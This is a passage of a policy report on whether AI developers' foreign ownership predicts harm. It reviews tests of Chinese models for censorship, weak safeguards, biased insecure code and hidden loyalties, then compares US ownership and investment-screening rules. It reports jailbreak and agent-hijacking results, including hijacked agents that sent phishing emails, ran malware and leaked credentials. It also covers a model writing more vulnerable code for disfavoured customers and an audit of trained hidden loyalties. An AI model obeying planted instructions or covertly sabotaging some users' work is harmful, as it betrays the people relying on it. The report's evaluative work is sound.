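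In some respects, the experiment probably exaggerates how hard a loyalty is to detect. The trained behaviour was weaker in Petri's conversations than in the ones written to test it, so some of the misses may reflect a weak loyalty rather than a poor audit. The auditors also did not examine the models' internal activity, where the probes had succeeded. However, Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could produce a loyalty that activates more reliably.

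### Four different findings about Chinese models

Most published tests of models from Chinese developers measure behaviour that ordinary use can reveal and do not look for hidden loyalties. People who cite these tests often treat four different findings as one.

| Finding | What the model does | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Refuses or slants answers on subjects a government restricts | Answers to the same questions in several languages, compared across developers |
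| Weaker safeguards | Gives in more often to dangerous requests or planted instructions | Success rates for the same attacks on different models |
| Insecure code | Writes programs with flaws, perhaps more of them for some customers | Flaw rates when only the customer's name changes |
| Deliberate sabotage | Does harm because somebody trained it to | A harmful pattern, plus training data, records or a witness showing intent |

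Tests have shown the first three in at least some Chinese models, though the evidence on code is more limited. None of the tests described here has shown the fourth.

### Censorship

The most systematic measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, matched misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

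Test results can vary greatly with the language used. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American firm that tested the model only in English would have seen little of this. These scores cannot be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had added questions since September.

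The models still give slanted answers when users run them on their own computers. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model refused 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some refusals, its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike was running the downloaded weights with no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the model itself.

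Public Chinese rules on generative AI explain the censorship. As CrowdStrike points out, they require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that might incite subversion or undermine national unity. A developer in China must follow these rules regardless of who owns it. Censorship is therefore good evidence of which government regulates a developer but poor evidence of who owns it.

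### Weaker safeguards

CAISI's 2025 study tested safeguards, the refusals and filters that keep a model from helping with harm, against jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model past its own refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

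Nine months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results for a model from another Chinese developer. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software refined by trial and error, though not as long as closed American models. It refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working exploit, step by step, for a known software flaw, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A month later, Z.ai held back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

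Safeguards can differ between two developers under the same national laws, and between successive models from one company. A company that spends little on safeguards will probably have weak ones, even if no foreign owner asked for that. A buyer can also measure safeguards directly. For open-weight models this measurement matters less than it seems because, as CAISI notes, anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

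### Insecure code

In its main experiment, CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for some customers than for others. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or that it was based in Tibet. They tried 121 versions of each task and ran every prompt five times, giving 30,250 answers per model. A second language model judged how secure each program was. On a sample of 85 programs that a person had also scored, it spotted vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

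When the prompt included no added detail, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When it said the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent were vulnerable. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is about 43 per cent, or 8 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the difference is roughly 48 flawed programs against 68. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in thirty comparisons, and CrowdStrike made 120, so the Tibet figure by itself is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the significant effects included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, where someone would have predicted them.

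*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes later tests by the company Hirundo, which found a similar gap in another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Applications that the model wrote for an American defence contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than those it wrote for a Chinese one. A Japanese report, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), put the rates at 70 and 59 per cent. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Telling the model to write secure code did not help.

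Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with the party's views. It reported that all the gaps disappeared and that the model still built working applications as often as before on ten other tasks. Hirundo publishes the retrained model, so it has an interest in the result. By 1 November, no independent tester had repeated the test and the Qwen team had not responded, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

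The absolute rates matter as much as the gap, since even the Chinese contractor's applications were hackable 59 per cent of the time. American models also write insecure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a test of four of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 programming tasks. They solved 83 to 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 24 to 36 per cent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to invite. The study had funding from Checkmarx, which sells software security and said it did not influence the design or the conclusions. The tasks differ from Hirundo's, so comparing the two studies' percentages would not show which models are more secure. A company choosing a coding model on security grounds would learn more from testing the model's code than from finding out who owns the developer.

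### Deliberate sabotage

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain R1's behaviour, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code could be a side effect of political training. Other researchers have found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which they call emergent misalignment. If political training taught R1 to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, that association might also make its work for them careless.

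Hirundo's retraining result fits this account, because removing the political slant also removed the difference in code. It does not rule out intent, since the retraining might have erased a deliberate bias along with an accidental one. But this would be an odd way to sabotage code deliberately, because the extra flaws are scattered and appear only some of the time, and an attacker would still have to find the programs that contain them. Although the cause hardly matters to a customer with a vulnerable application, it matters a good deal for an ownership rule, which assumes that an owner's aims influence the model. If the harm is a by-product of complying with Chinese content rules, changing the shareholders would not remove it.

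CAISI's later work has not tested for sabotage either. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capability, hijacking and refusals, and its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations miss. Lamerton and Roger's results make that plausible but do not show that it has happened.

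The most serious official accusation against Chinese developers in 2026 concerns how they build their models. In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models. The agencies accept that distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale and to the use of proxy services to get round the American companies' terms and regional blocks. They judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but do not say that it ordered them. Their dates are also imprecise, since they place DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among its targets.

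The advisory is evidence that these companies break other companies' rules when it benefits them, but not that their models harm users. If anything, it makes a Chinese model's behaviour harder to attribute to its owner, because part of that behaviour came from Claude, GPT or Gemini. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a future defect in a Chinese model might have come from an American countermeasure.

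### What a fair comparison with American models needs

Some of these tests include American models. In 2025, CAISI ran its jailbreaks, hijacking attacks and party-narrative questions on both American and Chinese models. CrowdStrike also sent its full set of prompts to Western models, but published their results only for the baseline and, in general terms, for Falun Gong. Readers therefore can't tell whether Western models also write worse code for some customers, or for which ones. One customer described in the prompts was run by the Islamic State, which might well affect an American model's code.

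The choice of test questions can favour one side. A test of agreement with Chinese party narratives will make nearly any American model look neutral, because nobody trained it on those narratives. An equivalent test for American models would ask about subjects on which Washington, or the developer's controlling shareholder, has a strong view. Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions would have shown up on such a test but not on CAISI's. In a Lawfare newsletter headline, Uren (2025) wrote that DeepSeek and Grok both "toe the party line".

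Test results also depend on how testers run the models. For its tests of safeguards in 2026, CAISI reached the American models through their developers' services, with the companies' extra filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, because that is how a customer who downloads them would use them. This is a sensible way to compare products, but it cannot show which developer trained the safer model. Comparing open-weight models from both countries under identical conditions would come closer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured hacking ability with the American models' filters switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in that study, but the results cannot show how its safeguards compare with those of the American products the public uses.

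A convincing test for customer-dependent sabotage would fix its list of customers and scoring method in advance, change only the customer's name, and run the same prompts in several languages on models from several countries. It would need many more than 250 answers per customer to detect a difference of a few percentage points. Someone who isn't selling a modified model or a security product should repeat it. CAISI rightly committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4's results, but it is part of a government that has declared the contest with China a priority. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to say that American AI "dominates".

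Finally, anyone comparing models by nationality has to decide whether a model built on another company's model belongs to the builder or the original developer. Luria notes that Cursor, an American coding company, and Harvey, a legal AI company, built models on Moonshot's Kimi, and that Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen. A buyer who checked only who owns Thomson Reuters would find no Chinese shareholder. Testing the finished model could still catch censorship or insecure code inherited from the original, but both checks might miss an inherited hidden loyalty.

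## How the law decides who controls a company

An ownership rule needs a way to identify the owner who matters, and American authorities use different tests. The committee that screens foreign investment looks for anyone with power over a company's decisions, however few shares that person holds. Sanctions and export officials mostly add up shares and use half as the threshold. A November 2026 Commerce Department rule on remote access to AI chips depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered. All of these tests require someone to find out who the shareholders are.

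### Power over decisions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has the broadest test. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not the holder uses that power. It can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, or from board seats, proxies, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together. There is no minimum percentage.

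The regulation lists ten kinds of important matters, and most of them would affect an AI developer's models. They include the operating budget, the choice of senior managers, major changes to research facilities, and significant contracts, which would include a developer's contracts for computing power. Two others concern security more directly. One is the company's policies on non-public technical information, and the other is the hiring or dismissal of employees with access to sensitive technology. An investor who could decide which engineers handle the model weights might therefore control the developer without holding many votes.

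The Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, included examples in the definition of control. A foreign fund controls an American company if it buys 7 per cent of it along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. A foreign investor with 9 per cent also has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control, nor does one with 20 per cent who has signed an irrevocable promise to stay passive.

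Minority investors usually want protection against the majority, and Treasury rules don't count six common protections as control. For example, an investor can block a sale of the whole company, block contracts between the company and its majority owner, or buy new shares to avoid dilution. These rights protect the value of a stake but give no say in running the business. CFIUS judges other protections case by case, so an investor with an unusual veto may not know whether it amounts to control until CFIUS has reviewed it.

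CFIUS also considers whether shareholders act together. Suppose an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10 per cent each. The five control the company only if they have an arrangement, even an informal one, to vote together, because they can then block any decision the American wants. The Committee also considers whether several investors answer to the same foreign state, which makes it harder for a government to hide its influence by dividing a stake between a national fund and a provincial one.

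### Rights that expose a small stake to review

CFIUS can review some foreign stakes that fall short of control if the company deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Critical technology mostly means technology under export controls, so developing AI does not by itself qualify a company. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the investor must also receive at least one of three things: access to material technical information that the company has not published; a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or a non-voting observer seat at board meetings; or involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, other than by voting shares.

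CustomsMobile's *§ 800.229 Involvement* lists giving input into a final decision, advising the person who makes it, and helping to choose the employees who make such decisions as forms of involvement. If a model counted as critical technology, an investor whom the developer only consulted about its release date could qualify as involved.

Not all information about a company counts as material nonpublic technical information. In an example from FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a fund learns that a company has completed a prototype but receives no technical details, so the information does not qualify. In an eCFR example, an investor in a fund sits on the fund's advisory board. The investor's indirect stake in a company the fund has bought into is not reviewable if the board has no power over the fund's investments and the investor gets no rights at the company.

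A board observer hears about unreleased models, security problems and plans for new data centres, but can't vote for a slanted model or order anyone to build one. Observer rights are therefore better evidence of a risk that secrets will leak than of a risk that someone will alter the model.

### Half the shares

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American sanctions. It treats a company as blocked if blocked persons, whose property Americans must freeze, together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. According to *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block, OFAC has historically applied this rule only to ownership on paper, not to control.

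The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the same ownership threshold in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Before the change, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS had listed those too. BIS complained in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, that listed companies could create new firms faster than the government could name them. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities together own at least 50 per cent.

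Restrictions under the rule pass down a chain of companies, which can produce odd results. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, then both firms are restricted, although the listed company has a claim on only a quarter of B's profits. Yet a firm in which the listed company directly owns 49 per cent is not restricted. BIS tried to address this by warning exporters that a significant minority stake or a shared board member is a red flag that calls for more checks. It also kept the power to list a firm below the 50 per cent threshold by name, and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

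The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal between the United States and China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Days before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the continuing truce. During the suspension, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed Chinese company is free of the restrictions unless BIS has named it. The risk from subsidiaries did not change in November 2025, so the suspension shows that governments also trade ownership thresholds for other things.

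While this rule waits, BIS has started to use a different test elsewhere, based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A headquarters is easier to check than a list of shareholders. But if three Chinese companies each held 20 per cent of a Singaporean developer, it would arguably have no parent, although Chinese companies owned most of it.

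### Looking behind the paper

Owners can avoid a 50 per cent threshold by arranging to hold less. OFAC has therefore begun to look past formal ownership, as its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) explains. In one case, Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire under sanctions, had moved a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through American banks. The government later added the company and the foundations to the sanctions list on the ground that he controlled them.

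Investors have faced penalties despite relying on the formal count. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, had a legal opinion that an investing entity connected to the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC fined the firm about $216 million in 2025 because its managers knew that Kerimov still had an interest and was acting through his nephew. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, had both legal advice and written assurances, and settled for about $11.5 million. Jenner & Block conclude that the 50 per cent rule is now only the minimum that investors should check.

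OFAC's advisory lists warning signs, including a sale at an implausible price, a transfer to a relative, a transfer close to the date of sanctions, and a former owner who remains involved. No single sign is decisive. This brings sanctions practice closer to CFIUS's approach and makes evasion harder, but investors lose the certainty that a fixed percentage was meant to provide. GVA Capital and IPI Partners both dealt with people they knew personally, whereas a fund that buys into an AI developer alongside forty strangers will seldom know as much about them.

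### A developer's test for its customers

Private companies use ownership tests too. Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse service to organisations, wherever they operate, whose ownership puts them under the control of places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The ban covers any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A 50-50 joint venture between an American and a Chinese company would therefore fall outside this threshold, whereas BIS's threshold of 50 per cent "or more" would cover it if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List. The general wording about control could still cover the joint venture, but the announcement does not define control.

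The test applies to customers, so its purpose is to prevent misuse and copying. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad could use Claude for military applications or to train rival models. The claim about Chinese law rests on the disputed reading of China's intelligence law. The concern about rival models doesn't depend on legal compulsion, because a company might copy a rival's model for commercial reasons.

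Enforcement has been difficult. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. The ownership threshold was not the problem, because an overseas subsidiary that ByteDance fully owns fails Anthropic's test by any measure. Anthropic has no power to inspect a customer's share register, so it has to rely on detection. It began identity checks in April 2026, and an updated policy took effect on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Some users with Chinese passports reported that Anthropic closed their accounts, while others kept access, though a passport doesn't prove where people live or who owns their employer.

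### Finding out who the owners are

The authorities differ greatly in how they learn about shareholders. In 2023 the Treasury confirmed that CFIUS may demand the identity of every foreign investor behind a deal, even a passive one in a fund that had promised confidentiality. Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues (2023), in *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors*, add that the parties may have only three days to answer. CFIUS keeps what it learns confidential, so exporters and customers cannot use it.

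Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, an exporter would be liable for supplying a restricted affiliate even if it did not know who owned the affiliate. If the exporter could not work out the ownership percentage, it would have to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS expected companies to manage this because they already check ownership to comply with sanctions, but it conceded that ownership data are poor in some countries.

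From January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large frontier developers to disclose their ownership in a statement. The disclosure threshold is 5 per cent for private companies and 50 per cent for public ones. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, bars a large frontier developer without a current statement from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially.

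A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can impose the penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's summary, interprets this heavier penalty as covering a failure to file the ownership statement.

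The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves several gaps. It defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which helps against owners who split a stake, but it does not define "beneficially own" or "interest". It is also unclear what a private subsidiary of a publicly traded group must file, because the 5 per cent threshold applies if the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50 per cent threshold applies if the parent is public. The Act exempts incident reports from public records requests, but not ownership statements. It requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but does not specify whether the list will name their owners.

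A developer can report its owners accurately only if it knows who they are, and a 9 per cent shareholder may be a shell company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 so that investigators could find out who owns such companies. The Act exempts large operating businesses, so a frontier developer would not have had to report, but small companies set up to hold its shares would generally have had to name their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury had estimated that the Act would cover 32.6 million companies, but in 2025 it exempted every domestic company and allowed foreign companies to leave out their American owners.

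In October 2026 New York's attorney general and 20 others sued to restore the requirement, according to *New York joins lawsuit challenging federal company ownership disclosure rollback* (2026). By their account, the change exempts more than 99.9 per cent of the companies, leaving fewer than 33,000 covered. They argue that the Treasury has in effect repealed a law that Congress told it to carry out, and that it has no authority to delete the reports it already holds, as it plans to do. If the states lose, New York's office will have no federal register to check a developer's statement against. Even if they win, the register would be open to investigators but not to the public.

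### One company under every test

Suppose a privately held American developer has 100 million shares. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and the founder's shares carry 20 each. A foreign state fund has ordinary shares and a board observer seat. A chip company has shares with no vote and no other rights. The remaining ordinary shares belong to about 200 investors and employees, each with less than 2 per cent.

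| Holder | Share of equity | Votes (millions) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 4% | 80 | 54.8% |
| State fund | 9% | 9 | 6.2% |
| Chip company | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 57% | 57 | 39.0% |

Now suppose that each of the first three holders in turn is the holder of concern. The holder is foreign for CFIUS, blocked for OFAC, on the Entity List for BIS, and based in an unsupported region for Anthropic. For CFIUS, the developer makes a critical technology, and for Anthropic, the developer is Anthropic's customer. BIS's Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, so in that row the developer is a Singaporean company with the same shareholders.

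| Test | State fund | Chip company | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS: control | No | No | Yes |
| CFIUS: reviewable minority stake | Yes, through the observer seat | No | Already has control |
| OFAC: 50% or more | No | No | No |
| BIS Affiliates Rule, if in force | No | No, but a red flag | No, but a red flag |
| Anthropic: more than 50% | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: general wording on control | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
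| New York, private company, counting equity | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| New York, private company, counting votes | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

The founder can replace the whole board, but none of the 50 per cent tests captures this power. Even if all three holders were blocked persons, OFAC's rule would not block the company, because their combined stake is only 43 per cent. OFAC could still sanction the company by name, as it did with Potanin's foundations. CFIUS would recognise the founder's control, but it reviews transactions, so it might have nothing to review if a foreigner started the company and never bought into it.

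The two results for the chip company conflict for a different reason. Its 30 per cent stake gives it a larger share of the profits than any other holder, but no say in how the developer is run. New York will list the chip company but not the founder if it counts equity, and the founder but not the chip company if it counts votes. Only the state fund will be listed either way, though it has less influence than the founder and less money at stake than the chip company.

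The tests conflict largely because they serve different purposes. OFAC wants to keep money from people under sanctions, so it makes sense to count claims on profits. BIS wants to stop goods from reaching a listed company, and a majority-owned subsidiary is an obvious route. Someone worried about a hidden loyalty, or about a few people using a model to seize power, needs to know who can choose the managers and change the training runs. CFIUS's definition suits that purpose best, but applying it takes officials with time, legal powers and access to contracts. An exporter with a thousand customers could not investigate each one this way, so BIS chose a numerical threshold.

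### One share with most of the votes

The gap in New York's law widens when a developer sells shares to the public. A publicly traded developer could have a billion ordinary shares with one vote each, and a single special share with about 1.004 billion votes, or 50.1 per cent of the total, and no claim on profits. The holder of the special share could elect the directors while owning about a billionth of the company's shares.

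Whether New York's statement would name this holder depends on what "a fifty percent or greater interest" means. The developer would list nobody if an interest is a portion of the equity, but would list only the holder of the special share if it includes voting power. The second reading fits how federal securities law ordinarily defines beneficial ownership, based on the power to vote or sell a share. But that law usually measures a percentage within one class of shares, and New York's legislators did not say they were using its definition.

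Even under the second reading, unless the developer's charter kept the special share's percentage fixed, the developer could issue 10 million more ordinary shares and no longer have to list anyone, because the holder would drop to 49.9 per cent. The holder would still win nearly every vote, because some shareholders never vote. CFIUS would probably call this stake a dominant minority. If the holder were a trust, the developer might satisfy the law by giving only the trust's name, without revealing who the trustees are or who can replace them.

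Federal rules fill part of the gap, because publicly traded companies must already report anyone who beneficially owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. The holder of the special share would therefore appear in their filings. This may be why New York set such a high threshold for public companies. But a chip company holding 30 per cent of the equity in non-voting shares would not have to appear in those filings, and it also falls below New York's threshold. The new office can make regulations, and could fix most of these problems by counting votes and equity separately and requiring developers to report whichever is larger. It could not lower the 50 per cent threshold, which is in the statute.

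## Screening of foreign investment in AI companies

New York's ownership statement will identify a developer's owners without restricting them. Inbound screening, the government review of foreign investment in domestic companies, lets officials block an investor or set conditions on the investment. CFIUS does this screening in the United States.

### One purchase, from filing to decision

Suppose the foreign state fund in the last section's example has not yet invested. It wants to buy 9 per cent of a private American AI developer and get a board observer seat. CFIUS can act only if the deal is a covered transaction involving a foreign person and a US business.

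A foreign person is a foreign citizen, government or organisation, or a company that one of them controls, even if that company is incorporated in the United States. For example, in January 2026 the President ordered HieFo, a Delaware corporation controlled by Chinese citizens, to give up assets it had bought from the American chip company EMCORE, according to the law firm memorandum *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (Paul, Weiss, 2026). A US business is one that operates in American interstate commerce, whoever owns it, so the American arm of a foreign company qualifies. For example, in 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese fund from taking over the American operations of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment.

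The fund's purchase would not give it control, but the observer seat makes the purchase a covered transaction if the developer deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A chatbot company that stores health details about millions of Americans might qualify through its data even if its models are not critical technology. In August 2026 the White House announced that it intends to widen the Committee's jurisdiction over critical technology, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

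Filing is compulsory in two situations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The first is when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a company of these three kinds. Under the regulations, a substantial interest requires at least 25 per cent of the votes. The second is when the company makes critical technology subject to export controls. The fund would have about 6 per cent of the votes, so only the second could apply.

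Otherwise, filing is voluntary, but many investors file anyway because CFIUS will not reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled it or broke the terms they agreed to. It can review a deal that nobody filed at any time. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American video equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and the President ordered it to sell Jupiter in 2025. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department went to court to enforce the order, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). If Jupiter had been an AI developer, Suirui would have had access to its models and research for five years before the order.

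The fund can submit a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. An investigation can add up to 45 days, and an extension in extraordinary circumstances can add another 15. If the case reaches the President, he has 15 days to decide. A notice can therefore take up to 120 days to resolve, or longer if the parties withdraw and refile it, which restarts the review.

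During the review, the Director of National Intelligence provides a threat analysis. The Treasury and a second agency then weigh the threat, the American company's weak points, and the consequences if someone exploited them. For the fund, officials would want to know whether its government collects foreign technology, what an observer would hear about unreleased models, and how much a rival state could do with that information.

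If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions that lets the deal go ahead. When the deal gives the investor a board observer seat, the simplest condition would be to drop the seat or to remove technical detail from the board papers the observer receives. For a larger stake, CFIUS could ask for a proxy agreement, under which someone acceptable to the government casts the investor's votes while the investor keeps its share of the profits.

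If the parties reject the terms, they usually abandon the deal. If they do not, CFIUS can refer it to the President, who may prohibit it if there is credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security and other laws do not adequately address the danger. The government does not have to show past misconduct. The President must announce the decision, but CFIUS must ordinarily keep secret even the fact that the parties filed.

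### The record for 2025

CFIUS reported the following totals to Congress in August 2026.

| Filings in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| **Declarations** | **140** |
| Cleared | 92 |
| CFIUS asked for a full notice | 36 |
| **Notices** | **207** |
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 10 |
| Subject to mitigation measures or conditions | 25 |
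| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Decided by the President | 2 |

The total of 347 counts filings, though it is often described as a number of transactions. Parties refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices within the year, so Kirkland & Ellis estimate that the 207 notices covered at most about 170 deals. Most withdrawals came after CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a security risk. Withdrawing gave them more time to consider its terms. Parties abandoned ten deals, seven over security and three for commercial reasons. Government shutdowns paused CFIUS's deadlines for more than 120 days in total, so some investors waited longer than the statutory deadlines suggest.

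Presidents rarely block foreign investments. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven such orders since 1990, nine of them against buyers with Chinese owners. None of the eleven target companies developed general-purpose AI models. Two of the orders, against ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly (the app it merged into TikTok) and Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, never took effect. President Biden blocked the steel deal, but President Trump had CFIUS review it again and then allowed it, so the outcome of a contested case can depend on who is in office.

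Lawyers disagree about the direction of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Paul, Weiss note that it imposed conditions in 35 cases in 2023 and 25 in 2025, and see a move towards clearing or stopping deals outright. Fenwick's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), emphasises continuity, because the 2024 figure was also 25. Both readings fit the figures, since the fall came between 2023 and 2024.

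The administration has also promised a fast track for investors from allied countries. In May 2025 the Treasury began a pilot, the Known Investor Program, in which frequent investors answer a long questionnaire in advance so that officials don't have to research them again for each deal. CFIUS's jurisdiction and procedure are unchanged. Covington reports mixed results, with a heavy burden on participants and no clear gain in speed or predictability. Even if the pilot improves, it can shorten only the part of a review that concerns the investor. If a trusted pension fund had a right to inspect an unreleased model, officials would still need to consider the risks of giving it that access.

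### G42 and Cerebras

The AI case with the fullest public record is Cerebras, a Californian maker of unusually large AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, bought about 1 per cent of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021 through an affiliate, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). G42 became by far Cerebras's largest customer, providing 83 per cent of its revenue in 2023. It then agreed to buy another $335 million of shares by April 2025, which GovCon Exec described as a stake of more than 5 per cent.

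American officials feared that companies in the Gulf could give China access to advanced American AI. The Emirati AI company G42 had worked closely with China's Huawei. According to the Gulf business news site AGBI (2025), G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the American government to get approval for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024.

Cerebras and G42 filed a joint notice with CFIUS about the sale of voting shares to G42. They later changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS had no authority to review it. AGBI reported that they asked in September 2024 to withdraw the notice.

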